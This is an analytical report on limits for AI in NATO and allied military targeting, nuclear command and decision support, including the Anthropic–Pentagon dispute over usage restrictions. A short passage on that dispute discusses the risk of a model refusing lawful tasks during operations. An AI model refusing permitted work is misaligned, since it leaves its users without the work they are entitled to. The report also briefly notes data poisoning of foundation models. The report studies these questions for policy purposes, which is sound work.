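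Allied Command Transformation (ACT) describes human judgement as "the ultimate authority". This could mean that an officer approves every attack, has a few seconds to stop an attack that the software will otherwise start, or sets the rules in the morning and leaves individual attacks to the software. The promise about engagement decisions suggests that an officer would approve each attack, but ACT's public descriptions don't specify the procedure. ACT's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) states that the project reflects NATO's emphasis on meaningful human control, but doesn't explain how that control would be measured.

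The promise also does not cover choices that the software makes before an officer decides. ACT gives the example of a system that reduces 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. Most of the other 9,000 may be clutter, but some could be real launchers, or targets that could be attacked with less danger to civilians. Officers can check the filter by examining a random sample of the rejected targets. If they examine 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the rejections were wrong, so up to about 90 could still be mistakes.

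ACT also plans to feed rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may attack), the commander's intent and legal thresholds into what it calls the "automated targeting system". A programmer can encode a ban on attacks within 200 metres of a listed hospital or school. That rule would not have protected the school in Minab, because the target database listed it as a military site. The ban on excessive civilian harm is harder to encode, because the law gives no number for "excessive". Whoever chooses a number makes a legal judgement, as with a cutoff score for fighters, and makes it before anyone has identified the targets.

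The project aims to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. Suppose a staff now spends 45 minutes gathering and matching reports and 15 minutes checking the target. Software could cut the total from 60 minutes to 25 by reducing gathering and matching to 10 minutes and leaving the check at 15. But the total would also be 25 minutes if gathering and matching took 20 minutes and the check took only 5. A headquarters that measured only the total would not notice that the check had been shortened.

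ACT expects the system to let smaller staffs validate more targets. If 20 officers check 500 targets in an eight-hour shift, they have about 19 minutes for each, while ten officers checking 1,000 would have less than five. Better tools may make up for some of the lost time, such as by showing old and new images side by side. NATO could make its promise of human authority testable by setting a minimum time for each check, or a minimum share of planted errors that officers must catch.

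The promise applies to an experimental project and does not bind members' own targeting systems. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*, NATO still had to assess the findings after the trials, but the chair of its Military Committee expected units on the eastern flank to have a working chain from sensors to weapons against drone swarms "next year". A swarm may leave only seconds for each decision, which would make it very hard for people to approve each attack. According to Știrile ProTV's *Politico*, a Romanian account of a Politico report on NATO's plans for that flank, people would still decide what AI-assisted drones strike, even where they no longer pilot them.

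### Language models, agents and unpublished guidance

SHAPE does not seem to have a public rule on language models or AI agents, though one may exist, since NATO does not publish all its guidance. In late 2024, Matthew Johnson, who directed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said that his team and NATO had jointly developed a version of the Pentagon's checklist for AI projects, adapted to NATO's principles. This version was not publicly available, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. It could limit particular uses, but outsiders cannot check.

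At least one ally has published a short list of prohibited uses. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Government of Canada guide for defence staff, has a section headed "What's not permitted", which forbids staff to enter protected information into public tools, replace legal or military advisers with AI, or use AI to verify critical intelligence.

NATO bodies already use language models. Allied Command Transformation created a digital assistant, AI FELIX, to reduce repetitive staff work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with the company's cyber-defence models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so at 250 words a minute, some 94,000 people would need a full working month to read that much. Much of it is probably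 computer code that the models process repeatedly, and nobody needs to read it all, but at this scale human overseers can check only selected results.

In the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, organised by a NATO-affiliated cyber centre, participants also built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Cyber defence differs from advising a commander, but this NATO-linked exercise used agents when there was no public rule on what they may do in a headquarters.

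Commanders have raised the question of trust but have not named uses of machine learning that should be ruled out or delayed. Adm. Pierre Vandier, who heads ACT, called trust "the most important thing," including trust in AI agents and decision-making tools, according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*. Maj. Gen. Rainer Beeck, NATO's cyberspace commander, said at the same conference that it was difficult to choose a classification for each kind of data. In ISS Tracker's *NATO governance policies need updating*, a NATO intelligence official named Lynch praised AI for speeding up imagery analysis and said that getting allies' AI to work together was partly a governance problem.

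### Advice from NATO's centres and scientists

In the JAPCC AI Handbook, Chochtoulas and colleagues advise commanders to introduce AI only where it can improve a clearly defined decision or process and where staff can verify its outputs against trusted sources. They say staff should treat anything a language model writes for a mission plan as a draft. They also call for rigorous validation and conservative assumptions in high-stakes settings.

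The rule about verification would exclude many uses if applied strictly. Staff can check a translation against the original and a driving time against a map, but they can't check a forecast of what an enemy brigade will do tomorrow against any existing source. The handbook lists command decision support as a military use of AI, so the rule probably applies mainly to the facts in a plan, not to every judgement in it. Staff could apply it to forecasts by having the software list the reports behind each one and checking those.

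The handbook describes human approval before each action as appropriate for decisions with legal or ethical consequences. For systems that act unless someone stops them, it calls for people with clear authority to intervene and for training in which they practice doing so under time pressure. It also warns about outside AI services. One question about fuel stocks reveals little, but thousands of questions from the same command could show an adversary where forces are gathering. This is a good reason not to use public chatbots for planning, even when no single question is secret.

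A list of departments where machine learning is safe to use would not work, because the risk depends on the consequence of an error and whether anyone can catch it in time. In the handbook's comparison of civilian and military logistics, an error in an online shop's supply software may delay a parcel, while a similar error in military software may send a convoy into an ambush.

In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, an article for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Scherrenburg proposes giving AI data-intensive, predictable tasks and leaving strategic, ethical and crisis decisions to people. He says machines should not make the final decision to use lethal force. But he also wants AI to simulate courses of action, criticise plans from the adversary's point of view and model geopolitical scenarios. His limits therefore apply to the leader's decision but not to the advice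 behind it. The models in Payne's war games made no concessions, so their options would have been a problem even with a person deciding.

Scherrenburg is inconsistent about missile defence. In one passage operators make the final launch decision, and in another AI fires interceptors autonomously because people would be too slow. An exception for incoming missiles may be sensible, but it means the dividing line can't simply be the use of weapons. He concludes that how much to hand over to AI depends on the impact of a decision at that moment. To apply this, someone has to judge the impact before the software acts.

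By contrast, JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the same centre as the handbook, recommends training commanders, lawyers and politicians to be comfortable with "limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement" in applying lethal force. It would allow highly automated operations at lower levels of command and keep strategic targeting under central control where appropriate. It also identifies the relationship between people and AI in tactical targeting as a major question that doctrine and policy still have to address.

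NATO's Science and Technology Organization has mostly produced methods and warnings. Its report on meaningful human control offers ways to achieve it, according to GovConExec. A study the Atlantic Council conducted with the organization's Office of the Chief Scientist concluded that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation but does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability. The study recommends integrating AI purposefully across the alliance and does not propose keeping it out of command.

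At the end of their March 2026 handbook for all NATO commands, Chochtoulas and colleagues ask governments and the alliance for clear direction on which uses of AI are acceptable and how much human control each function needs. They probably would not have asked if headquarters already had a usable list.

### Seven uses compared

The table leaves out the centres' advice. "Conditions" means the six principles, above all testing within a defined use case.

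| Use | Position | What NATO has stated | What follows by inference | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and summary | Permitted with conditions | Use generative AI "as soon as possible", where applicable | Staff may use a tested tool; no principle requires a check of every summary | After testing, which must continue |
| Logistics | Permitted with conditions | The principles apply to all AI | A tool tested for supply may not choose targets | After testing, which must continue |
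| Image sorting | Permitted with conditions | The principles apply to all AI | A new season or region needs new tests | After testing in those conditions |
| Target nomination | Permitted with conditions | Software may reduce 10,000 candidates to 1,000 | Officers need not see the other 9,000 | After testing, but no pass mark is public |
| Course-of-action advice | Permitted with conditions | A headquarters presentation lists advice to decision-makers as an opportunity | "Planning" is too broad to be one use case | After testing, but no pass mark is public |
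| Engagement approval by software | Excluded in Next Generation Targeting; unsaid in both strategies | People keep authority over engagement decisions | Software may not approve an attack by itself | No end date or test stated |
| Nuclear use | Unsaid in both strategies | Neither strategy mentions it | The principles would apply, as to any other AI | No specific limit stated |

The table contains no permanent ban agreed by all allies. The reliability principle comes closest to a "not yet", because a headquarters has to wait for the system to be tested for the intended use. Testing must continue throughout the system's life, so permission should lapse when engineers change the model or staff change the task. But there is no pass mark, so two headquarters could read the same test report and reach opposite decisions.

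To be usable, a temporary ban should state the test a system must pass before the ban is lifted. For example, NATO could bar a detector from nominating launchers as targets in snow until it has found 90 per cent of them in an independent winter trial, and reimpose the ban each time the detector is retrained. Such a rule would be harder to write for systems that recommend courses of action, because experts disagree about what counts as a good plan. The promise about engagement decisions includes no test that would end it. NATO may intend it to be permanent, but the JAPCC article on targeting shows that some officers expect human involvement to shrink.

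The omission of nuclear weapons is the hardest entry to interpret, because the published versions of both strategies are summaries and NATO handles nuclear policy separately. An official explaining the alliance's 2026 nuclear statement said that planning and communications should let allies decide "at the speed of relevance", according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. That goal is about speed, and it leaves open whether software may help prepare the options. The allies that have nuclear weapons have made their own commitments about human control.

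## What limits have governments, the Red Cross, companies and researchers proposed?

The three NATO members with nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain and France, have promised to keep people in control of any decision to use those weapons. Governments agree on much less about conventional war, and very little about software that only advises. Their proposals, and those of the Red Cross, companies and researchers, differ in what they forbid, whom they bind and what would end the limits they set. Most are political promises, which a government can drop without breaking any law.

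### Nuclear launch, warning and advice

In July 2022, the three governments submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated most of this wording that October. Britain also promised in its 2022 policy on military AI to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first joint statement of this kind by the United States and China.

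The US–China statement is much narrower because it leaves out "informing". A president deciding whether to launch relies on early-warning officers to report whether missiles are on their way and on advisers to present the options. Under the US–China wording, software could do both jobs as long as the president made the decision. The 2022 wording also requires people to stay involved in the critical parts of that work, but an officer who reads out a machine's summary would arguably meet that requirement.

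The false alarm of November 1979, caused by an exercise recording, shows why this gap matters. People controlled the nuclear weapons throughout, so a rule about the launch decision would have changed nothing. The alarm ended because officers could check with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles. If future software merged all the sensor reports before anyone saw them, officers could lose that check even though a person would still decide whether to launch.

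Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose software assesses the sensor data once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and wrongly reports an attack once in a million assessments. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, there would be more than 500 false alarms for every real one. A president with minutes to decide would need to know this and have evidence from another source.

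Those who want a human to make the launch decision argue that nobody can undo a nuclear strike, and that no machine can earn enough trust because nobody can run thousands of realistic trials of a nuclear war. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known opposing case in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, so the United States should consider an automated system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. They may be right that time would be short, but missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so a president does not have to answer one within minutes.

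In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further by prohibiting AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not cover nuclear targeting, the choice of what each weapon would hit. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from that too. Planners choose most nuclear targets long before a crisis, so software that helped them could shape every option a president sees.

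The ban was not yet law in November 2026. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's bill in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiations on a final version were under way.

International consensus weakens once a text covers more than the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

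### The American directive on autonomous weapons

For conventional weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive binds the US military, but the Pentagon can amend it without asking Congress. The Arms Control Association points out that "appropriate levels" has not been clearly defined.

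The directive does not cover decision support because it regulates weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Suppose software nominates a building, an officer approves it after 20 seconds, and a missile flies to the coordinates. The missile does not count as autonomous because the officer selected the target, however little the officer knew about the building. A drone designed to select such a building by itself could need approval from senior officials before development.

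Defenders of this line can reply that an officer who approves a target can also refuse it, that the law of war already covers the officer's decision, and that a special review for every map and database would be unworkable. This is a good reply for a strike planned over days, but a much weaker one when an officer receives 200 recommendations a day and has time to check only 40.

The Senate draft would add detail by requiring systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records might have allowed the US military to say whether it had used AI in the 2024 strike in al-Qaim. The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. How much of this would apply to planning software depends on which systems the final law covers. The draft also urges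 the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check performance, but the administration proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### European policies

Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands also apply their limits mainly to weapons. In its 2022 policy, Britain called weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted partially autonomous ones under conditions. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control. The Dutch government rejects those outside meaningful human control.

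In 2022, at the UN's talks on conventional weapons, France, Germany, the Netherlands and other European states proposed banning lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest.

Critics can object that such a ban would forbid almost nothing. No commander wants a weapon that nobody can control, and a system with an off switch and a responsible officer could be allowed even if the officer had no time to use the switch. Supporters can answer that a narrow ban is more likely to win wide agreement, and that regulation of other weapons would set most of the limits.

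Neither part of the scheme targets advice. Britain's JSP 936 does cover course-of-action tools, but it explains how teams should make them dependable and does not list excluded uses. All four policies also depend on the government in office.

### The Paris declaration, REAIM and the UN

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, France launched a declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. About two dozen states, most of them European, signed it and promised not to let weapons operating completely outside human control make life-and-death decisions. The United States did not sign. Both the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's separate, general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

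The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, cover military AI more broadly, including decision support. The United States and China both endorsed the first call to action, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, which repeated the three nuclear powers' wording about "informing and executing". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

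More specific texts may have reduced support, but the American government also changed between the second and third summits, and three summits are too few to tell which explanation is right.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2 for a resolution on AI in the military domain. It affirms that international law applies to such AI throughout its life cycle and asks states for their views. The resolution is broad enough to cover decision support, but it does not prohibit any use of AI, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

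Supporters of voluntary texts argue that they spread a common vocabulary and good habits quickly, while a treaty could take decades. The argument is plausible for smaller allies still writing their first policies, but such texts help less with the United States and China, which have the most advanced systems.

### The Red Cross on decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most detailed proposal about AI advice. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contains the ICRC's conclusions and a study it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, based on expert interviews and desk research. The ICRC's main premise is that the law of armed conflict places obligations on people, so a person must judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Technical indicators may inform that judgement but cannot replace it.

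Under this limit, a machine would not be allowed to decide that civilian harm was acceptable, even if it estimated that harm better than any officer.

The ICRC urges caution about using machine learning in decisions on force, especially in tools that predict or recommend, but it does not ask armed forces to give up decision-support systems. It acknowledges that commanders must assess information from all available sources and that well-designed software may help. It contrasts software that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with software that reports 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The second output combines a detection, an identification, a judgement of threat and a plan. If four people used to make those judgements in turn, each could catch a mistake by the one before, but an officer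 who receives them together can only accept or reject them as a whole.

The ICRC therefore wants officers to be able to understand and challenge the software's output, check it against another source and have time to deliberate. It adds that relying on a single system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the law. In the Minab case, staff would have had to check the school's entry in the target database against a separate source, such as a recent satellite image.

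Armed forces can object that delay also leads to deaths, because a launcher may fire while an officer looks for a second source, and an enemy with faster software will act sooner. The ICRC replies that slowing down can protect civilians, and cites US Army training material that recognises "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Both can be true, since an army can delay a strike on a fixed building by an hour but can't delay its response to an incoming missile. The ICRC sets no minimum time for either decision. Its recommendations bind armies only where they restate existing law or a government adopts them.

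### Trabucco and Larsen's conditions for Denmark

*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) examines how Denmark should adopt AI for military command. Trabucco and Larsen studied doctrine, interviewed seven Danish and American military and industry experts, and used case studies that included Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems. They conclude that Denmark would benefit from more AI in command because it would process information faster and improve decisions. They do not propose banning any uses.

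The most useful condition Trabucco and Larsen recommend is giving Danish commanders enough information about how a system was trained and tested, and about its risks, to meet the legal standard for their decisions. The law judges a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. A commander who knows that a detector has never processed images of snow has a reason to order another look in winter. A commander who had not been told this could fairly claim to have acted reasonably, and whoever withheld the test results would then be responsible for the mistake.

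They also examine whether Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, applies to decision support. If a targeting tool counts as a means or method, lawyers would have to review it before it enters service, which would partly close the gap in the American directive. Otherwise, the article would require a review only of the weapon itself, such as a missile.

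They warn about opaque proprietary models and commercial cloud systems, but advise Denmark to use commercial models adapted for military use. They also want the armed forces to assess new command systems with ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group wrote for AI in general. ALTAI is a self-assessment, so it does not provide an independent judgement. They would probably reply that a small country can't build everything itself, and their advice to work with NATO allies in the region could spread the cost of testing.

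### Researchers who want generative AI kept out

Some researchers want to ban generative AI from certain military uses. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot, argues in a 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*, that these models are too unreliable to control weapons because they make things up. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker also address decision support. They want armed forces to keep commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, out of intelligence, surveillance and targeting, partly because the training data contain personal information and an adversary can poison the data.

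These premises imply different conditions for lifting the ban. If the problem is unreliability, a government could lift the ban once a model passed a demanding test. If the problem is the training data, a higher test score would not help, but training a model on data that an army controls might.

The best reply to both is that a force should regulate the task rather than the technology. A conventional classifier that selects people for attack can do far more harm than a language model that translates a captured document for a linguist to check. But a ban on one technology is much easier to check than a rule about "appropriate" use, because an inspector can find out whether a language model is connected to a weapon.

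### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested a limit the company had set. The American military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court filing that it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

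Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports, and it also worries about the effect of AI surveillance on civil liberties. The Pentagon maintains that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose and that private suppliers may not dictate operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Because the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the disagreement is mostly about who may set the limit.

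On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the government's record for these actions "slim". Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the second court that it had to sue in two courts because the government used two statutes.

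In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism and given it no chance to respond. She also rejected the government's argument that Anthropic might keep a back door into models it had delivered. Lin found that it had none, and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

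The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other statute, decided differently. In April it refused to suspend that designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic may have noble intentions but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions built into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her calling the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing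 in May.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the September ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would probably rehear the case, but he based this on only three cases since 2018.

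| Limit | What it rules out | Whom it binds | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Two governments, politically | A change of policy |
| Senate draft for 2027 | AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | US military, if enacted | Repeal |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that do not allow "appropriate" human judgement | US military | Amendment by the Pentagon |
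| Paris declaration | Life-and-death decisions by weapons completely outside human control | Its signatories, politically | Withdrawal |
| ICRC recommendations | Software making legal judgements in attacks | Armed forces, where existing law already requires it | No level of accuracy |
| Trabucco and Larsen | No use, but commanders must know the test results | Danish forces, if adopted | No end stated |
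| Cummings | Generative AI in weapon control | Nobody yet | Arguably, proof of reliability |
| Anthropic's terms | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Customers who accept them | The company's consent |

### Are a supplier's terms a sound place for limits?

Anthropic's two restrictions would still have allowed most headquarters uses of Claude, such as summarising intelligence, drafting plans or nominating targets for a person to approve. Press reports describe a use of this kind on the first day of the Iran war, when Claude reportedly suggested targets inside Maven. Reducing the risk of bad advice would require a different limit.

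A supplier also struggles to enforce its terms. According to Axios, Anthropic argues that it cannot control its models once the government has deployed them on classified systems. It would therefore depend on the customer to keep the agreement, or on training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Refusal works only if the purpose of a request is clear from the information the model receives. A request to label the vehicles in a picture looks the same whether an analyst or an automated gun will use the answer.

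The Pentagon has reason to worry about the opposite error, in which the model refuses a lawful task during an operation, but it can test for this by giving the model representative lawful tasks and counting the refusals. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at the May hearing treated the unpredictability of AI itself as grounds for the designation. That reasoning would apply to every supplier of language models, including whichever one replaces Anthropic.

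Suppliers can also change their terms quickly. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can buy from another. Officers using a platform such as MSS NATO, which can run models from several companies, could face different restrictions depending on the model.

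Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, conclude from the dispute that the state should control the limits. In their design, suppliers provide replaceable models, and state-controlled software decides which model gets a task, applies the restrictions, logs the result and requires human approval before action. This would let a force change suppliers without losing its safeguards and stop suppliers from changing those safeguards through updates. The paper is conceptual, and the design is untested. Wei and Shu also assume that a state in control of the restrictions will want good ones, but that state could also switch them off.

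The case for suppliers limiting use through their contracts is strongest where governments have set no limits. An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to decide which uses of force a country permits, and its law would bind every supplier equally. But until Congress passes such a law, a contract may be the only enforceable limit on a particular use.

Suppliers also know things their customers don't, especially what they have tested. An aircraft maker publishes the speeds and loads at which its aircraft is safe, and an air force that wants to exceed them has to do its own tests. An AI company could state that it has not shown its model to be reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and the contract could forbid that use until an independent team had tested it. This term would address the reliability argument, but it would not settle whether a government should use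 the same model for mass surveillance, where a more accurate model could be more dangerous to civil liberties.

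## What does waiting cost, and can 32 allies keep to a common limit?

Requiring an independent team to test a model before a headquarters uses it protects people from the model's errors. But until the testing is done, staff must rely on their old methods, which are slower and produce errors of their own. Supporters of early deployment argue that more people will die under those old methods. In NATO, a limit that only some allies keep also does little if others send output from untested models to the same headquarters.

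### The case for deploying early

Allied Command Transformation says NATO's greatest weakness against drone swarms and missile salvos is the delay between receiving information and making a decision. Its commander, Adm. Pierre Vandier, told reporters in Paris in February 2025, "If you do not adapt at speed and at scale, you die," according to Defense News.

The argument is strongest for targets that move. Suppose a launcher fires and drives off 40 minutes later. A staff that needs 60 minutes to decide will be too late to hit it, while one that needs 25 leaves 15 minutes for a missile to arrive before the launcher moves and fires again. Saving those 35 minutes makes almost no difference if the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week.

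Staffs also have more data than they can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day. Nobody needs to look at every picture of open sea, but without software, a staff leaves most pictures unseen, including some that show a launcher or a new school.

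The software's errors should be compared with the errors people make without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, point to two American strikes made without such systems. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In 2015, an American gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42.

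The Kunduz hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list, so even a hand-coded rule that compared coordinates with it could have helped. In the Belgrade case, however, the planners' databases still gave the embassy's old address. Software that read the same databases would have repeated the mistake, and staff who used Maven made a very similar one at Minab.

The last argument is that some lessons come only from use. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. The corps then worked with developers in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. When soldiers noticed that a detection algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, developers improved it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore want new tools in command centres during real operations.

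But the corps learned about the weather in exercises, where a wrong choice killed nobody, so its experience supports practicing with a tool early more than relying on it early in war. A headquarters can also run a tool alongside its staff during a real operation and compare the results without acting on the tool's advice. That wouldn't show how people behave once they depend on the tool, but it would reveal many of the model's own errors.

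Speed can also hurt the side that has it. The Atlantic Council warns that having less time to decide impairs commanders' thinking, and in one of its scenarios governments race for AI advantages that do not exist.

### Where the figures come from

In July 2026 European press reports, such as 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian account of the *Times* report, presented the figure of 20 operators doing the work of 2,000 as a fact about NATO's system. The figure is older and describes an American unit. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Probasco relied on interviews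 and a visit to one exercise, and did not define performance or give an error rate. *Beyond Targeting* later dated the result to 2022, while CSIS's explainer dated it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The comparison is between an exercise and a war. The two figures may also count different things, since the 2,000 seem to include people who supported the cell, while the 20 excludes the engineers at no fewer than 21 companies who helped to build the software. Satellites and networks also improved a great deal over those two decades, regardless of machine learning.

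The savings might come from having software assemble the data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the assembling for a staff of 2,000, the analysis would still occupy 60 people. For 20 people to do the same work, they would have to complete each piece of analysis in a third of the time. Cukor's estimate is rough, though, and may not fit the 2003 cell.

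US Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people share the work, each person has 72 seconds per decision.

In May 2026, NATO Allied Command Transformation called cutting targeting delay by over half a "strategic goal" of Next Generation Targeting. The wording is firmer on the project's own page, where the system "will" achieve this. Neither page gives the current delay in minutes, so outsiders would struggle to check a claim of success.

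| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people for 2,000 | US Army corps, in exercises | Staff numbers at similar, undefined performance |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Hope of US Army leaders | Speed; not a result |
| Delay cut by over half | NATO goal | Speed; not a result |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before | US strikes on Iran, as described by CSIS | Number of targets |
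| A further fivefold gain from language models | Unnamed NGA official quoted in Manson's book | Speed |
| 97% of time spent assembling data | Cukor's estimate | Use of staff time |

The case for speed may be right, but these figures, the best known in its favour, do not measure accuracy or outcomes such as launchers destroyed before they fired again or civilians killed by mistake. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but supports this by describing how users validate the software's labels rather than citing error rates.

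### Why a shared system does not create shared rules

Breaking Defense points out that engineers created Maven to join separate databases inside the US military, and that doing the same for NATO's members could make combined operations much easier to plan. But allies who share data may still disagree about what they can lawfully attack. American lawyers treat objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, including oil installations whose sales fund the war. Most allies require a closer link to the fighting. A model trained on past American targets would reflect the American view, and might rank an oil depot highly for an allied staff whose own lawyers would have taken it off the target list.

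NATO cannot easily settle such differences. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* notes that members assess ethics and threats differently, and that the alliance has no way to enforce AI standards. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published before NATO had an AI strategy, argued that AI could worsen old obstacles to military cooperation and recommended international agreements and standards to address them.

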